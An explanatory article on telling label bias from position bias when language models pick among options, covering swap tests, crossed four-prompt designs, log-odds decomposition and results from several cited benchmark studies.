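# Telling label bias from position bias in the choices of language models

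## What are label bias and position bias?

Label bias and position bias distort how a large language model chooses from a list of options. A model with label bias favors options marked with a particular symbol, such as A or 1, while a model with position bias favors options in a particular place in the list, such as first or last. Both can affect the results when researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions to test its knowledge, have it judge other models' output, survey it, or learn which of two wrongs it considers worse.

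Suppose we ask a model, "Which is worse? A) breaking a promise to a friend. B) reading a stranger's letters," and it answers "A". It may have chosen that option because of the broken promise. But it may also favour the letter A regardless of the text beside it, or favour whichever option comes first. The answer fits all three explanations, and repeating the same prompt a hundred times would not help to choose between them.

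An option's *content* is what it says, apart from its label and position. Its *label* is the symbol or word that names it and that the model gives as its answer, such as A, 1 or Option B. Its *position* is its place in the printed list. *Label bias* is a pull toward a label regardless of the option's content and position, and *position bias* is a pull toward a position regardless of the option's content and label. The usual prompt prints A first and B second, so each label always appears in the same position. A *slot* is such a pairing of label and position, for example "A, printed first". *Selection bias* refers to both biases together, as they appear in an experiment that compares only slots.

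If the researcher swaps the promise and the letters and the model still answers "A", the content did not determine the answer. The label and the first position both remain possible causes, because A was printed first both times. Separating them requires a crossed design, a set of prompts in which content, label and position vary independently, so that B is sometimes printed first.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) define selection bias as a tendency to answer with particular option IDs (labels). They propose two causes, position bias and "token bias", which is their name for label bias. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) use "selection bias" only for a preference for certain letters, "order sensitivity" for answers that change when the options change order, and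 "option bias" for the whole phenomenon.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses "labeling" and "ordering" biases and measures an "A-bias". A model's A-bias is the probability that it answers A, averaged over the possible orders of the contents, minus the 1/k that an unbiased model would give to A among k options. All 43 models surveyed had a substantial A-bias. But the main measurement kept the letters in alphabetical order, so A always came first, and the result doesn't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position.

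The names can also mislead, so what the experimenter varied is a better guide to which bias was measured. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a count of answer letters under the heading "answer-position bias". The model Jais answered C to 49.0% of the English questions, although C was right for only 21.9%. When options are lettered in order, C is also the third option, so the count cannot show whether the model favored the letter or the position.

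### How a model gives its answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a character or a number. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure uses these probabilities to pick one token and appends it to the text, and then the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the procedure favors more probable tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one.

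If the prompt demands a bare label, the first token holds the whole choice. A researcher can then stop before the sampling step and read the *first-token probability* of each label. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, built a study of moral comparisons on this reading. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence moral violations, headed "Situation 1)" and "Situation 2)", and asked for the number of the worse one. The probability of choosing the first situation is

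P(1) / (P(1) + P(2)),

which leaves out whatever probability went to other tokens. If "1" has a probability of 0.54 and "2" has 0.36, the model chooses situation 1 with probability 0.60. One reading of the prompt yields that number, whereas a psychologist would have to ask a person the same question many times to estimate it.

A model's vocabulary may contain several tokens for the same answer, such as the letter with and without a space in front of it, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds their probabilities together. Commercial providers return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, or for none. Wasson and colleagues received five for GPT-5.2 and twenty for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which gives no probabilities.

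The alternative is to let the model write and work out from the text which option it chose. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, points out that both methods give the same result when the text is a single letter and the temperature is 0. The results can differ when the model writes more. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways that relying on the first token can fail. The most probable first token may not be a label, as in a reply that begins "I believe the answer is A", or it may look like a label but actually be an article, as in "A possible answer could be C".

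The gap between first-token and text answers was wide in older chat models. On opinion-survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals account for part of this. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that one version of Google's Gemma scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text on MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects. The choice of reading also changes how much bias a study finds. Across ten shuffles of the options in Wang and colleagues' study, text answers varied less than first-token answers for five of the six models.

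Newer models keep to the format far better. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, the two labels together received on average between 98.4% and 99.99% of the probability, depending on the model, so answers would rarely begin with anything else. However, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Wasson and colleagues had to switch this off because they could not extract the probabilities after the reasoning. The same models may choose differently when they reason first.

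### Why a label or a place might attract a model

A language model can favour a label regardless of the content of the options. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed this in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave the model one negative and one positive film review with their ratings, then asked it to rate the string "N/A". A neutral model would give each rating a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They proposed word frequency in the training text as one cause. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and how often it chose a topic correlated with how common the topic's name was (r = 0.67). In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to option letters, because "A" is also an English word and occurs far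 more often than "D".

Frequency in English cannot be the whole explanation, though, because different models favour different letters. Zheng and colleagues gave two models 1,000 exam questions in which each letter was the correct answer 250 times. Llama-30B, an early model from Meta, chose A most often (34.6%), while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often (32.3%). In the medical study, Jais answered A to only 13.0% of the English questions.

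A second possible cause is that models pick up habits from exam papers in their training data. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions, it put the right answer at B or C about 80% of the time, and suggests that its training material may have had the same skew. This evidence concerns writing questions, not answering them, and the skew could again reflect either the letters or the middle positions. Zheng and colleagues also considered training data, but found that models of different sizes within one family, trained on the same text, did not share a consistent preference. They guessed that the data, the order of training and the size of the model interact.

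*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including ones that reason before answering, still strongly favor one answer word in yes/no questions.

Position bias needs its own explanation, since options without letters still appear in an order. Lelièvre and colleagues mention that a model may favour the last option because it processes the prompt from left to right and reaches that option most recently. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar with worked examples. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. Because these were examples rather than answer options, the result makes a recency effect in option lists plausible but does not demonstrate one.

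Survey research on people offers little guidance on whether a language model will favour early or late options. Respondents tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, but Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) caution in *GYROval* that this pattern does not carry over directly to a model.

These are all proposed causes, but they at least show that a model could have either bias without the other, or have both with opposite effects on its choices.

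### The ambiguity in a working system

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Its score of 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions looked unremarkable, but it chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22, where an even spread would give each letter about 12.5. Correcting an earlier stage, which picked the papers to read, did not change these counts, so the lean toward D arose in the step that composes the answer. D was the last option on every list, and Chauhan concluded that a single ordering cannot show whether the system prefers the letter D or the final position.

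To correct the bias, he asked each question again with the option texts reversed and then rotated, kept the letters in their usual order, and took a majority vote. Four answers changed and accuracy rose to 92%. But this didn't show whether the bias was toward the letter D or toward the last position, because each text appeared in several slots and the vote would weaken either one.

The count also overstates the bias, because D was the right answer to more than an even share of the questions. At 92% accuracy, the corrected system got only four of the 50 questions wrong, and it still answered D 20 times, so D must have been right at least 16 times. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions, describes the reverse confusion, in which a model's preference for a slot looks exactly like knowledge of the content because the right answers happen to sit there.

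### Why moral comparisons are more exposed

Exam questions have known correct answers, so researchers can use them to detect selection bias. Zheng and colleagues moved all the correct answers in MMLU to the same letter, one letter at a time. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answers were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. The questions were the same, so the 27-point gap comes from which slot held the correct answer.

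A moral comparison offers no such check. The scenarios that Didenko and colleagues use have two defensible options each, and a model's score is the share of its answers that fall on one side of a value dimension. Wasson and colleagues likewise accept that a conflict between values can have more than one legitimate answer. If a model leans toward the first slot, and the options that express one value appear there more often, the lean raises the score for that value and looks like a preference for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give an example from survey research, where reversing the two answers to a question about the respondent's sex could change whether GPT-2 appears to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

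Without an answer key, a researcher can still detect selection bias by showing the model every pair in both orders and counting how often it picks each label. But when the two answers conflict, the researcher has no standard for deciding which one to keep.

Moral pairs are also often close, and a close pair takes little to tip. Zheng and colleagues model the probability of an answer as the product of two parts, a prior for the slot and a belief about the content. (Their prior absorbs label and position bias together.) For two options this means that the odds of a choice are the content odds multiplied by the slot odds. Suppose the first slot has odds of 1.5 to 1 in its favour:

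| Probability of choosing x on content alone | x printed first | x printed second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The same bias does not change the first verdict but reverses the second. On exam-style benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changes answers mostly when the two leading options are close in probability.

Collections of moral dilemmas deliberately include such cases. MoralChoice, a widely used set that Didenko and colleagues describe, has 687 scenarios in which human annotators largely agree on the better action, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 without consensus, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Disagreement among people does not prove that a model is undecided, but the probabilities that Wasson and colleagues read off also suggest indecision. They tested 60 sets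 of 21 moral comparisons each. The model's choices all had a probability of at least 0.9 and fit a single ranking in only 8 of those sets.

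## How can an experiment tell the two biases apart?

A question with two options, x and y, can take four forms, because either option can come first and either label can come first. Many experiments use only one or two of these forms, and whether they can tell label bias from position bias depends on which ones they use.

A simple model makes this exact. The odds of choosing x are the probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing y, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, positive values favour x and negative values favour y. Zheng and colleagues multiplied a content term by a slot term, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. If the slot term is itself the sum of a label part and a position part, then

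log-odds of choosing x = c + λa + πp,

where a is +1 if x carries label A and −1 if it carries label B, and p is +1 if x comes first and −1 if it comes second. The number c is the model's *stance*, its preference between the contents once label and position effects cancel. The label bias is λ, positive for a pull toward A. The position bias is π (here just a symbol, not the circle constant), positive for a pull toward the first position.

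Suppose that c = 0.4, λ = 0.6 and π = −0.5. This model mildly prefers x, and it has a pull toward the letter A and a slightly weaker pull toward the second position. The four forms of the question then give these results:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Log-odds of choosing x | Value | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A) x | B) y | c + λ + π | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A) y | B) x | c − λ − π | 0.3 | 0.57 |
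| 3 | B) x | A) y | c − λ + π | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 4 | B) y | A) x | c + λ − π | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The model looks almost unbiased when label A comes first, because swapping the two texts barely changes its probability of choosing x. When label B comes first, the same swap raises that probability from 0.33 to 0.82.

A researcher who can read first-token probabilities needs to run each prompt only once. The log-odds of choosing x are ln(P(A)/P(B)) when x is labeled A and ln(P(B)/P(A)) when x is labeled B. Without those probabilities, the researcher has to sample many answers to each prompt, or fit the equation to single answers from many pairs, using the same λ and π for every pair. A single answer at temperature 0 shows only whether the log-odds are above or below zero.

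### A single prompt and the swap test

A single prompt gives only the sum c + λ + π, which is 0.5 in the example. The sum would be the same for a model with a stance of 0.5 and no bias, or for a model that prefers y (c = −0.5) and has a label bias of 1 and no position bias.

Counting answers over many questions helps somewhat more. If chance decides which text comes first, the effect of the stances averages out, and a surplus of A answers shows a bias toward the option that is both labelled A and printed first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that judge which of two responses is better, reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini in 17. The paper uses "A" to denote the first response and calls the result position bias. If the judges also saw that letter, a bias toward it would produce the same counts.

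The swap test uses prompts 1 and 2, in which the texts trade places while A stays on top. Adding and subtracting the two log-odds gives

(L₁ + L₂) / 2 = c and (L₁ − L₂) / 2 = λ + π,

or 0.4 and 0.1 in the example. The test recovers the stance, but it yields the two biases only as a sum. A model with a label bias of 0.1 and no position bias would give identical results, as would one with a position bias of 0.1 and no label bias. At temperature 0 the example model would choose x both times and pass the test without any sign of trouble.

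*BayesJudge* (2026) uses a swap test, presenting pairs of summaries to model judges in both orders. It estimates one "position bias" parameter per judge, with negative values indicating a pull toward the later summary. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of the 908 cases that the study counts as biased, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later summary in both orders. If a judge answers with the letters A and B, the parameter corresponds to λ + π, so a pull toward the letter B would explain these results as well as a pull toward the later position would. DeepSeek's near-zero value could also come from large label and position biases that offset each other.

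Zheng and colleagues raised the same doubt about an earlier finding that GPT-4, as a judge, favoured the reply from "Assistant 1", because that reply had the number 1 and also came first. They also criticised a study that attributed order effects to position bias without varying the letters.

### Shuffling the labels

Zheng and colleagues weakened the link between label and position by shuffling the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter can then mark an option in any position, so if a model chooses one letter unusually often over many questions, that suggests a bias toward the letter itself. With two options, shuffling puts B first in about half of the prompts.

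Prompts 3 and 4, in which B always comes first, also form a swap test. The average of L₃ and L₄ is again c, and half their difference, (L₄ − L₃) / 2, is λ − π. In the example this is 1.1, eleven times the value with A first. At temperature 0 the model would answer "A" to both prompts, whereas it chose x both times when A came first. But this pair alone could not separate the biases either, because a label bias of 1.1 with no position bias would also fit the results.

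A researcher can solve the problem by mixing prompts that list A first with prompts that list B first, and recording both the label and the position of every answer. The surplus of A answers then reflects λ, and the surplus of answers from the first position reflects π. Zheng and colleagues instead relied on one statistic, the spread of *recall* across labels. A label's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer has that label. They reasoned that if shuffling hardly changes the spread, position bias contributes little to it.

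The spread shows the size of a bias but not its direction, which weakens the inference. With two options, it reflects the size of λ + π before shuffling and the size of λ afterwards. These sizes are equal if π is zero, but also if π = −2λ. A model with λ = 0.3 and π = −0.6 would have a slot pull of −0.3 before shuffling and a label pull of +0.3 afterwards. Its spread would stay about the same even though its position bias was twice as strong as its label bias. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) judged the shuffling test inconclusive on empirical grounds, because the change in spread varied widely between models.

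Recall also needs an answer key, which moral comparisons lack. Researchers can instead count how often the model chooses each label and each position, if each text appears equally often with each label and in each position. Random shuffling achieves this only on average over a large set of questions. It therefore gives average biases for the set but not the model's stance on a particular pair, which the researcher may have tested in only one arrangement.

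### Removing or replacing the labels

Another approach is to print the options without labels. The model then has no label to favour, so any remaining effect of the order of the texts is due to position bias. Half the difference between the results for the two orders gives π for unlabelled lists. Subtracting this from the λ + π of an ordinary swap test gives λ only if position bias is equally strong with and without labels.

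Removing labels also changes the task, because the model must answer with the text of an option. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write out the whole option. For the open models, they calculated the probability of each option's text, corrected for length, and took the most probable option as the answer. Accuracy usually fell, and they attributed the drop to this way of scoring. In a moral comparison, the score could depend on phrasing as well as judgment, since a wrong described in common words may score higher than one described in rare words.

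Alzahrani and colleagues distinguish three ways to score a multiple-choice answer. *Symbol scoring* lists the options and compares the probabilities of their labels. *Hybrid scoring* also lists the options but compares the probabilities of their texts. *Cloze scoring* presents the question with one option at a time and compares how well each text fits. Without a list, neither bias can arise. But the prompt never contains all the options together, so a question such as "Which of these is worse?" loses its meaning. Hybrid scoring presents the options together, so it is better for testing position bias.

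*SCOPE* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to interpret the effect of removing labels. Its preliminary experiment on MMLU had four conditions, with labels present or absent and the order of options fixed or shuffled. The model performed worse when the labels were absent and the options were shuffled, and *SCOPE* concludes that it could no longer rely on shortcuts. But performance would also drop if questions were simply harder to answer without labels. The experiment also never varied which label went with which position, so it does not measure label bias and position bias separately.

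A researcher can keep the task the same but replace A, B, C and D with symbols that have no usual order, so that no arrangement of the labels looks out of order. Alzahrani and colleagues used common symbols ($, &, # and @) and rare tokens such as § and a Cyrillic letter. They compared shuffling the symbols while the answer texts stayed in place with shuffling the texts while the symbols stayed in place, but they report that they could not quantify how much each bias contributed.

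A model can be biased toward a symbol just as it can toward a letter. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) used both letters and symbols as labels for two options. Llama 3.1 chose B over C in 76.70% of cases and % over * in 76.73%. Symbols therefore need the same balancing as letters, and a λ measured for % and * does not give the λ for A and B.

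### The crossed design

A crossed design puts all four prompts to the model for every pair. The three unknowns follow directly:

c = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄) / 4 = (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.7 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.4

λ = (L₁ − L₂ − L₃ + L₄) / 4 = (0.5 − 0.3 + 0.7 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.6

π = (L₁ − L₂ + L₃ − L₄) / 4 = (0.5 − 0.3 − 0.7 − 1.5) / 4 = −0.5

The formula for λ adds the results of the two prompts in which x is labeled A and subtracts the results of the two in which x is labeled B. Position cancels because x comes first once and second once in each pair, and the stance cancels because it enters all four results with the same sign. The formula for π works the same way, with label and position exchanged.

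Three of the four prompts would be enough to find three unknowns if the effects really do add up. The fourth makes it possible to check that assumption. The remaining contrast,

d = (L₁ + L₂ − L₃ − L₄) / 4,

compares the average log-odds when A comes first with the average when B comes first. It is zero in the example. If the averages were instead 0.4 with A first and −0.2 with B first, c would be 0.1 and d would be 0.3. The model would then prefer x when the labels are in their usual order and y when they are not, and a researcher should report the two stances separately.

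Brucks and Toubia varied label and position independently. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of two sets was closer to a reference set labelled A. The two candidates were labelled B and C, and each pair appeared in all four combinations of order and labelling. Three further variations (letters or symbols, "closer" or "farther", with or without a justification) brought the total to 32 prompts for each of 180 triplets. GPT-4 chose the first candidate in 63.21% of cases and B over C in 74.27%. The prompts put B first as often as C, so neither preference can explain the other. When the labels were letters in their usual order and the question used "closer", GPT-4 chose the first candidate, B, in 91.67% of cases. From that figure alone, one could not tell whether the label or the position caused the preference. The researchers dropped the 5.43% of prompts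 to which GPT-4 gave no usable answer, so the four arrangements may be slightly unequal in number.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, arrive at the same four prompts by making one change at a time to the standard prompt. With two options, they start from prompt 1 and exchange the labels but leave the texts in place (prompt 3), move the lines with their labels attached (prompt 4), or move the texts but leave the labels in place (prompt 2). They then count how often the model's choice changes. If the effects add up, the difference in log-odds is 2λ for the exchanged labels, 2π for the moved lines and 2(λ + π) for the moved texts. But exchanging the labels or moving the lines also puts B on top, so any effect of that unusual order (the contrast d) is mixed with the bias. Using all four prompts together removes this problem.

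Their results for Winogrande, a two-option test of language understanding, show that a swap test can fail to tell the two biases apart. Swapping the texts changed all the answers of the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 99.56% of those of the next size up, so the two models looked the same. Exchanging only the labels changed 4.27% of the smaller model's answers and 88.67% of the larger one's, which shows that the smaller model was following the position and the larger one the label.

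The table below compares the designs, assuming that the effects are additive. The two designs that keep either the texts or the labels fixed start from prompt 1.

| Design | Prompts per pair | What it gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | c + λ + π | 0.5 |
| Swap test, A first | 2 | c; λ + π | 0.4; 0.1 |
| Swap test, B first | 2 | c; λ − π | 0.4; 1.1 |
| Exchange labels, keep texts in place | 2 | λ; c + π | 0.6; −0.1 |
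| Move lines with their labels attached | 2 | π; c + λ | −0.5; 1.0 |
| Remove labels, use both orders | 2 | c and π for unlabelled lists | needs new prompts |
| Crossed design | 4 | c; λ; π; the check d | 0.4; 0.6; −0.5; 0 |

### Cancelling the biases or separating them

The swap test can cancel both biases without separating them. Averaging its two log-odds gives c whatever λ and π are, so a researcher who only wants the stance may not need to know either of them. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that there is no need to distinguish the two laboriously when a method removes both. For 1,000 moral comparisons with two options each, a swap test takes 2,000 prompts, while a crossed design takes 4,000.

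To cancel both biases, an experiment must vary both the order of the lines and the labels. If a researcher randomises the order but always calls lying A and stealing B, position bias cancels but label bias remains. In the example, the average would be c + λ = 1.0, which gives x a probability of 0.73, while the stance alone gives 0.60. If the researcher exchanged the labels but always printed x first, the average would be c + π = −0.1, which gives x a probability of 0.48, and the result would favour y.

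The average should also use log-odds if the strength of the stance matters. Averaging probabilities preserves which option the model favors but understates how strongly it favors it. With a stance of 0.4 and a slot pull of 3, both in log-odds, the model chooses x with probability 0.97 in one arrangement and 0.07 in the other. The average is 0.52, close to indifference, although the stance alone corresponds to 0.60. Zheng and colleagues noticed that averaging over arrangements flattened their models' probabilities, and this arithmetic is one likely reason.

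Even a correct average does not help a researcher choose a remedy. Removing the labels would take away the example model's pull toward A and leave a position bias of −0.5, five times its slot pull of 0.1 with labels. Something similar may happen in practice. Zheng and colleagues found that selection bias in two Llama 2 models rose slightly on two exam benchmarks after they removed the labels, and they suggest that label bias and position bias had been counteracting each other.

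Training a model to choose consistently can also leave both biases in place if they offset each other. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing the same content after the texts swapped places. In the equation, this training pushes λ + π toward zero but does not directly push either term toward zero. On PreferenceBench, a set of response pairs, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B made the same choice in 87.2% of pairs when label and position changed together, but in 62.8% when only the labels changed and 66.9% when only the order changed. Offsetting biases would explain the gap, but the unusual order of the labels may also have confused the model, since its accuracy fell from 86.2% to about 75%.

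Separating the two biases also matters when the results have to hold for other prompts. A swap test with the labels A and B measures the effect of that pair, and if the next study uses 1 and 2, both the label bias and the position bias may change. In Brucks and Toubia's experiment, GPT-4 chose the first candidate in 53.55% of cases when the labels were letters and in 73.35% when they were symbols. This is an *interaction*, in which the strength of one bias depends on another feature of the prompt. Finding one requires a crossed design with several sets of labels.

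In yes/no questions, the answer word also expresses a verdict. To account for this, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, crosses label and order with a third factor, whether the question asks about approving or opposing an action.

### More than two options

With k options, there are k! ways to order the texts and k! ways to order the labels (k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k), so testing every combination takes (k!)² prompts. That is 4 prompts for two options, 36 for three and 576 for four.

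Cyclic shifts need only k prompts for a list of k items, instead of the k! needed to test every order. In each shift, the top item goes to the bottom and the others move up one position. Zheng and colleagues shift the texts this way while keeping the labels in alphabetical order, so each text appears once in each slot. This extends the swap test to longer lists, but it has the same limitation, because the label A still always comes first.

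To separate the biases, the researcher shifts the texts and the labels independently. For k options, this takes k² prompts, so four options take 16. Each text then appears exactly once with every combination of label and position. For example, "breaking a promise" appears with the label C in third position in one prompt and in first position in another.

In principle, four prompts are enough to separate the average effects of label and position when there are four options. If the texts are w, x, y and z, the orders wxyz, xwzy, yzwx and zyxw can go with the label orders ABCD, CDAB, DCBA and BADC, respectively. Every text then appears once with each label and once in each position, and every label appears once in each position. However, so few prompts provide little data for checking whether the effects are additive. With two options, two prompts are not enough to separate the effects.

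Cyclic shifts also leave most neighbours together. If y follows x in the original list, it follows x in every shift except the one that puts x at the bottom and y at the top. If a model judges an option partly by the one above it, the shifts would not remove the resulting bias. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues therefore added a reversed list to their four shifts. When they trained on all 24 orders of the texts instead of these five, one measure of accuracy on a short version of MMLU rose from 75% to 77%, but training took nearly five times as much computation. In earlier work on exam questions, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that other sets of k arrangements reduced selection bias about as well as cyclic shifts did. Neighbours therefore seem to matter only a little on exam questions. They might matter more in lists of moral options, because a model could judge each wrong by comparing it with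 the one above.

### Is a list that starts with B a fair test?

A list that starts with B is unusual, and a model may handle it worse than an ordinary list. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling the labels makes the prompt less natural, and when they did so, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. The crossed design may therefore measure the effect of the unusual labels as well as bias.

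The contrast d partly addresses this worry, because it shows whether the stance on a pair changes when B comes first. It is more informative over many pairs. If the content influences the model's choices less in the unusual order, its stances will shrink toward zero, both on pairs where it prefers x and on pairs where it prefers y. These changes would roughly cancel in the average of d. A plot of the stance with B first against the stance with A first would still show the shrinkage, because the points would follow a line with a slope below 1.

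A harder problem is that the unusual order may change the biases themselves. Suppose a model has no position bias, but its label bias toward A is 0.8 when A comes first and 0.2 when B does. The formulas would then give λ = 0.5 and π = 0.3, so the change in label bias would appear as a position bias. More prompts with the same two labels can't rule this out, because prompts with A first measure only the sum λ + π. The split into λ and π therefore describes the average over both orders, and applying it to the ordinary prompt assumes that label bias is the same in both.

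Unfamiliar symbols, such as § and a Cyrillic letter, offer a partial check because they have no normal order. If a crossed design gives a similar π with these symbols and with letters, the unusual order of the letters probably did not cause it. If the two values differ, the cause is uncertain, because changing the symbols can also change position bias, as it did for GPT-4.

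## Do models favour a label wherever it stands in the list?

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, many language models favoured some labels over others even when the labels had no fixed place in the list. It is less clear how much of selection bias comes from labels and how much from position, because two groups ran the same test and drew different conclusions. The models are also old. Most are either base models (not trained as chat assistants), such as GPT-2 and the first Llama models, or early chat models, such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results show that label bias can be strong, but they don't measure it in current models.

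### Twenty models with and without labels

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models: 15 from the Llama and Vicuna families (Vicuna is a chat model built on Llama), four versions of Falcon, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science, mostly four options) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options).

Their measure of selection bias, RStd, is the standard deviation of recall across the labels, in percentage points. Unlike a count of answers, it does not rise just because one letter is correct more often. With four options, a model that always gave the same letter would have an RStd of about 43, and a model with no preference would have one near zero, however many questions it got right.

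Shuffling the labels hardly changed RStd for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model in the researchers' table of shuffling results. It went from 5.5 to 5.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC. Removing the labels lowered it to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC. The researchers also removed the labels for the other models, and the table below gives RStd before and after for eight of the 20 models.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
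|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 18.5 → 5.2 | 9.9 → 4.9 | 21.6 → 7.9 |
| Llama 30B | 8.5 → 7.0 | 4.6 → 5.3 | 11.2 → 7.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 → 9.6 | 6.0 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 5.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 → 4.9 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 7.3 → 4.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 12.8 → 7.0 | 8.2 → 7.3 | 3.1 → 4.4 |
| Vicuna 1.3 7B | 5.3 → 1.9 | 8.6 → 3.1 | 8.3 → 0.9 |
| Falcon 40B | 6.7 → 6.1 | 6.8 → 6.4 | 15.9 → 6.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 → 1.0 | 3.3 → 0.6 | 2.2 → 2.1 |

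Without labels, RStd on MMLU fell in 18 of the 20 models, and the average dropped from 12.4 to 6.0. When the researchers cut the questions down to two options, the format of most moral comparisons, most models also showed less bias without labels.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias is a primary cause of selection bias. After shuffling, the letters no longer had fixed places, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured some of them about as much as before. Removing the letters removed most of its bias. Neither result would be enough alone, since a strong position bias that works against the label bias can leave the spread unchanged after shuffling. But such a position bias should produce a large spread without labels, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed almost none. Together, the results are good evidence that this model's bias on MMLU came mainly from the letters, provided that its position bias was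 about as strong with labels as without them.

The case is weaker for the other 19 models. Their tabulated results cover only the removal of the labels, which also meant scoring the options' texts instead of their letters. Alzahrani and colleagues show that the change in scoring can reduce the spread by itself. When they switched to hybrid scoring, which keeps the letters in the prompt, the average RStd of their 11 models on MMLU fell from 7.7 to 3.7.

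One possible reason is that label bias acts only when the model has to answer with a letter. Another is that scoring by text hides position bias, because if some options have much higher probabilities just because of their wording, a mild pull toward the first position will change few answers. Zheng and colleagues' results with five worked examples in the prompt favour the first explanation. With those examples, removing the labels reduced average RStd from 9.4 to 3.3 and raised average accuracy on MMLU by 1.2 points, whereas without examples it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Strong interference from wording would probably have made the answers worse even with the examples.

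The bias that remained without labels, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to position, followed no clear pattern. It was small for Vicuna 1.3 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo but substantial for Llama 30B and Falcon 40B. Removing the labels nearly doubled Llama 2 13B's bias on ARC, an increase the paper calls slight, but reduced it on CommonsenseQA, so the importance of position depended on the questions as well as the model.

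### The same test with eleven models

Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on MMLU with six Llama 2 models and five others from the Mistral, Yi and Phi families. They shuffled whole lines, keeping each letter with its answer. This time shuffling changed the spread. RStd rose in five models and fell in six. For example, it rose from 8.5 to 23.7 in Llama 2 7B and fell from 11.0 to 1.9 in Llama 2 Chat 70B. All 11 models became less accurate, but the effect on RStd varied, so the researchers judged the test inconclusive.

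Their results rule out a general claim that shuffling leaves selection bias unchanged, but the test remains informative. If RStd still compares recall across letters, as in the experiment they were repeating, the remaining spread measures label bias, because each letter now appears in every position. MMLU has about 3,500 questions per letter, so chance alone would produce a spread of roughly one point or less. Small differences in difficulty between questions with different correct letters might explain a value of 1.9, but not one of 23.7. On this reading, label bias varies widely between models, from very little to a great deal.

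Both groups tested the three Llama 2 Chat models on MMLU without worked examples, and the models started from similar values of RStd. Their results can therefore be put side by side:

| Model | Ordinary → shuffled labels (Alzahrani and colleagues) | With → without labels (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 16.1 → 15.5 | 13.5 → 5.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 12.8 → 5.2 | 14.3 → 2.9 |
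| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 11.0 → 1.9 | 12.8 → 7.0 |

The 7B model looks similar to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its bias persisted when the letters were shuffled and mostly disappeared when they were removed, which suggests label bias. The 70B model, by contrast, had little preference among shuffled letters, and more than half of its bias remained without letters, which suggests position bias.

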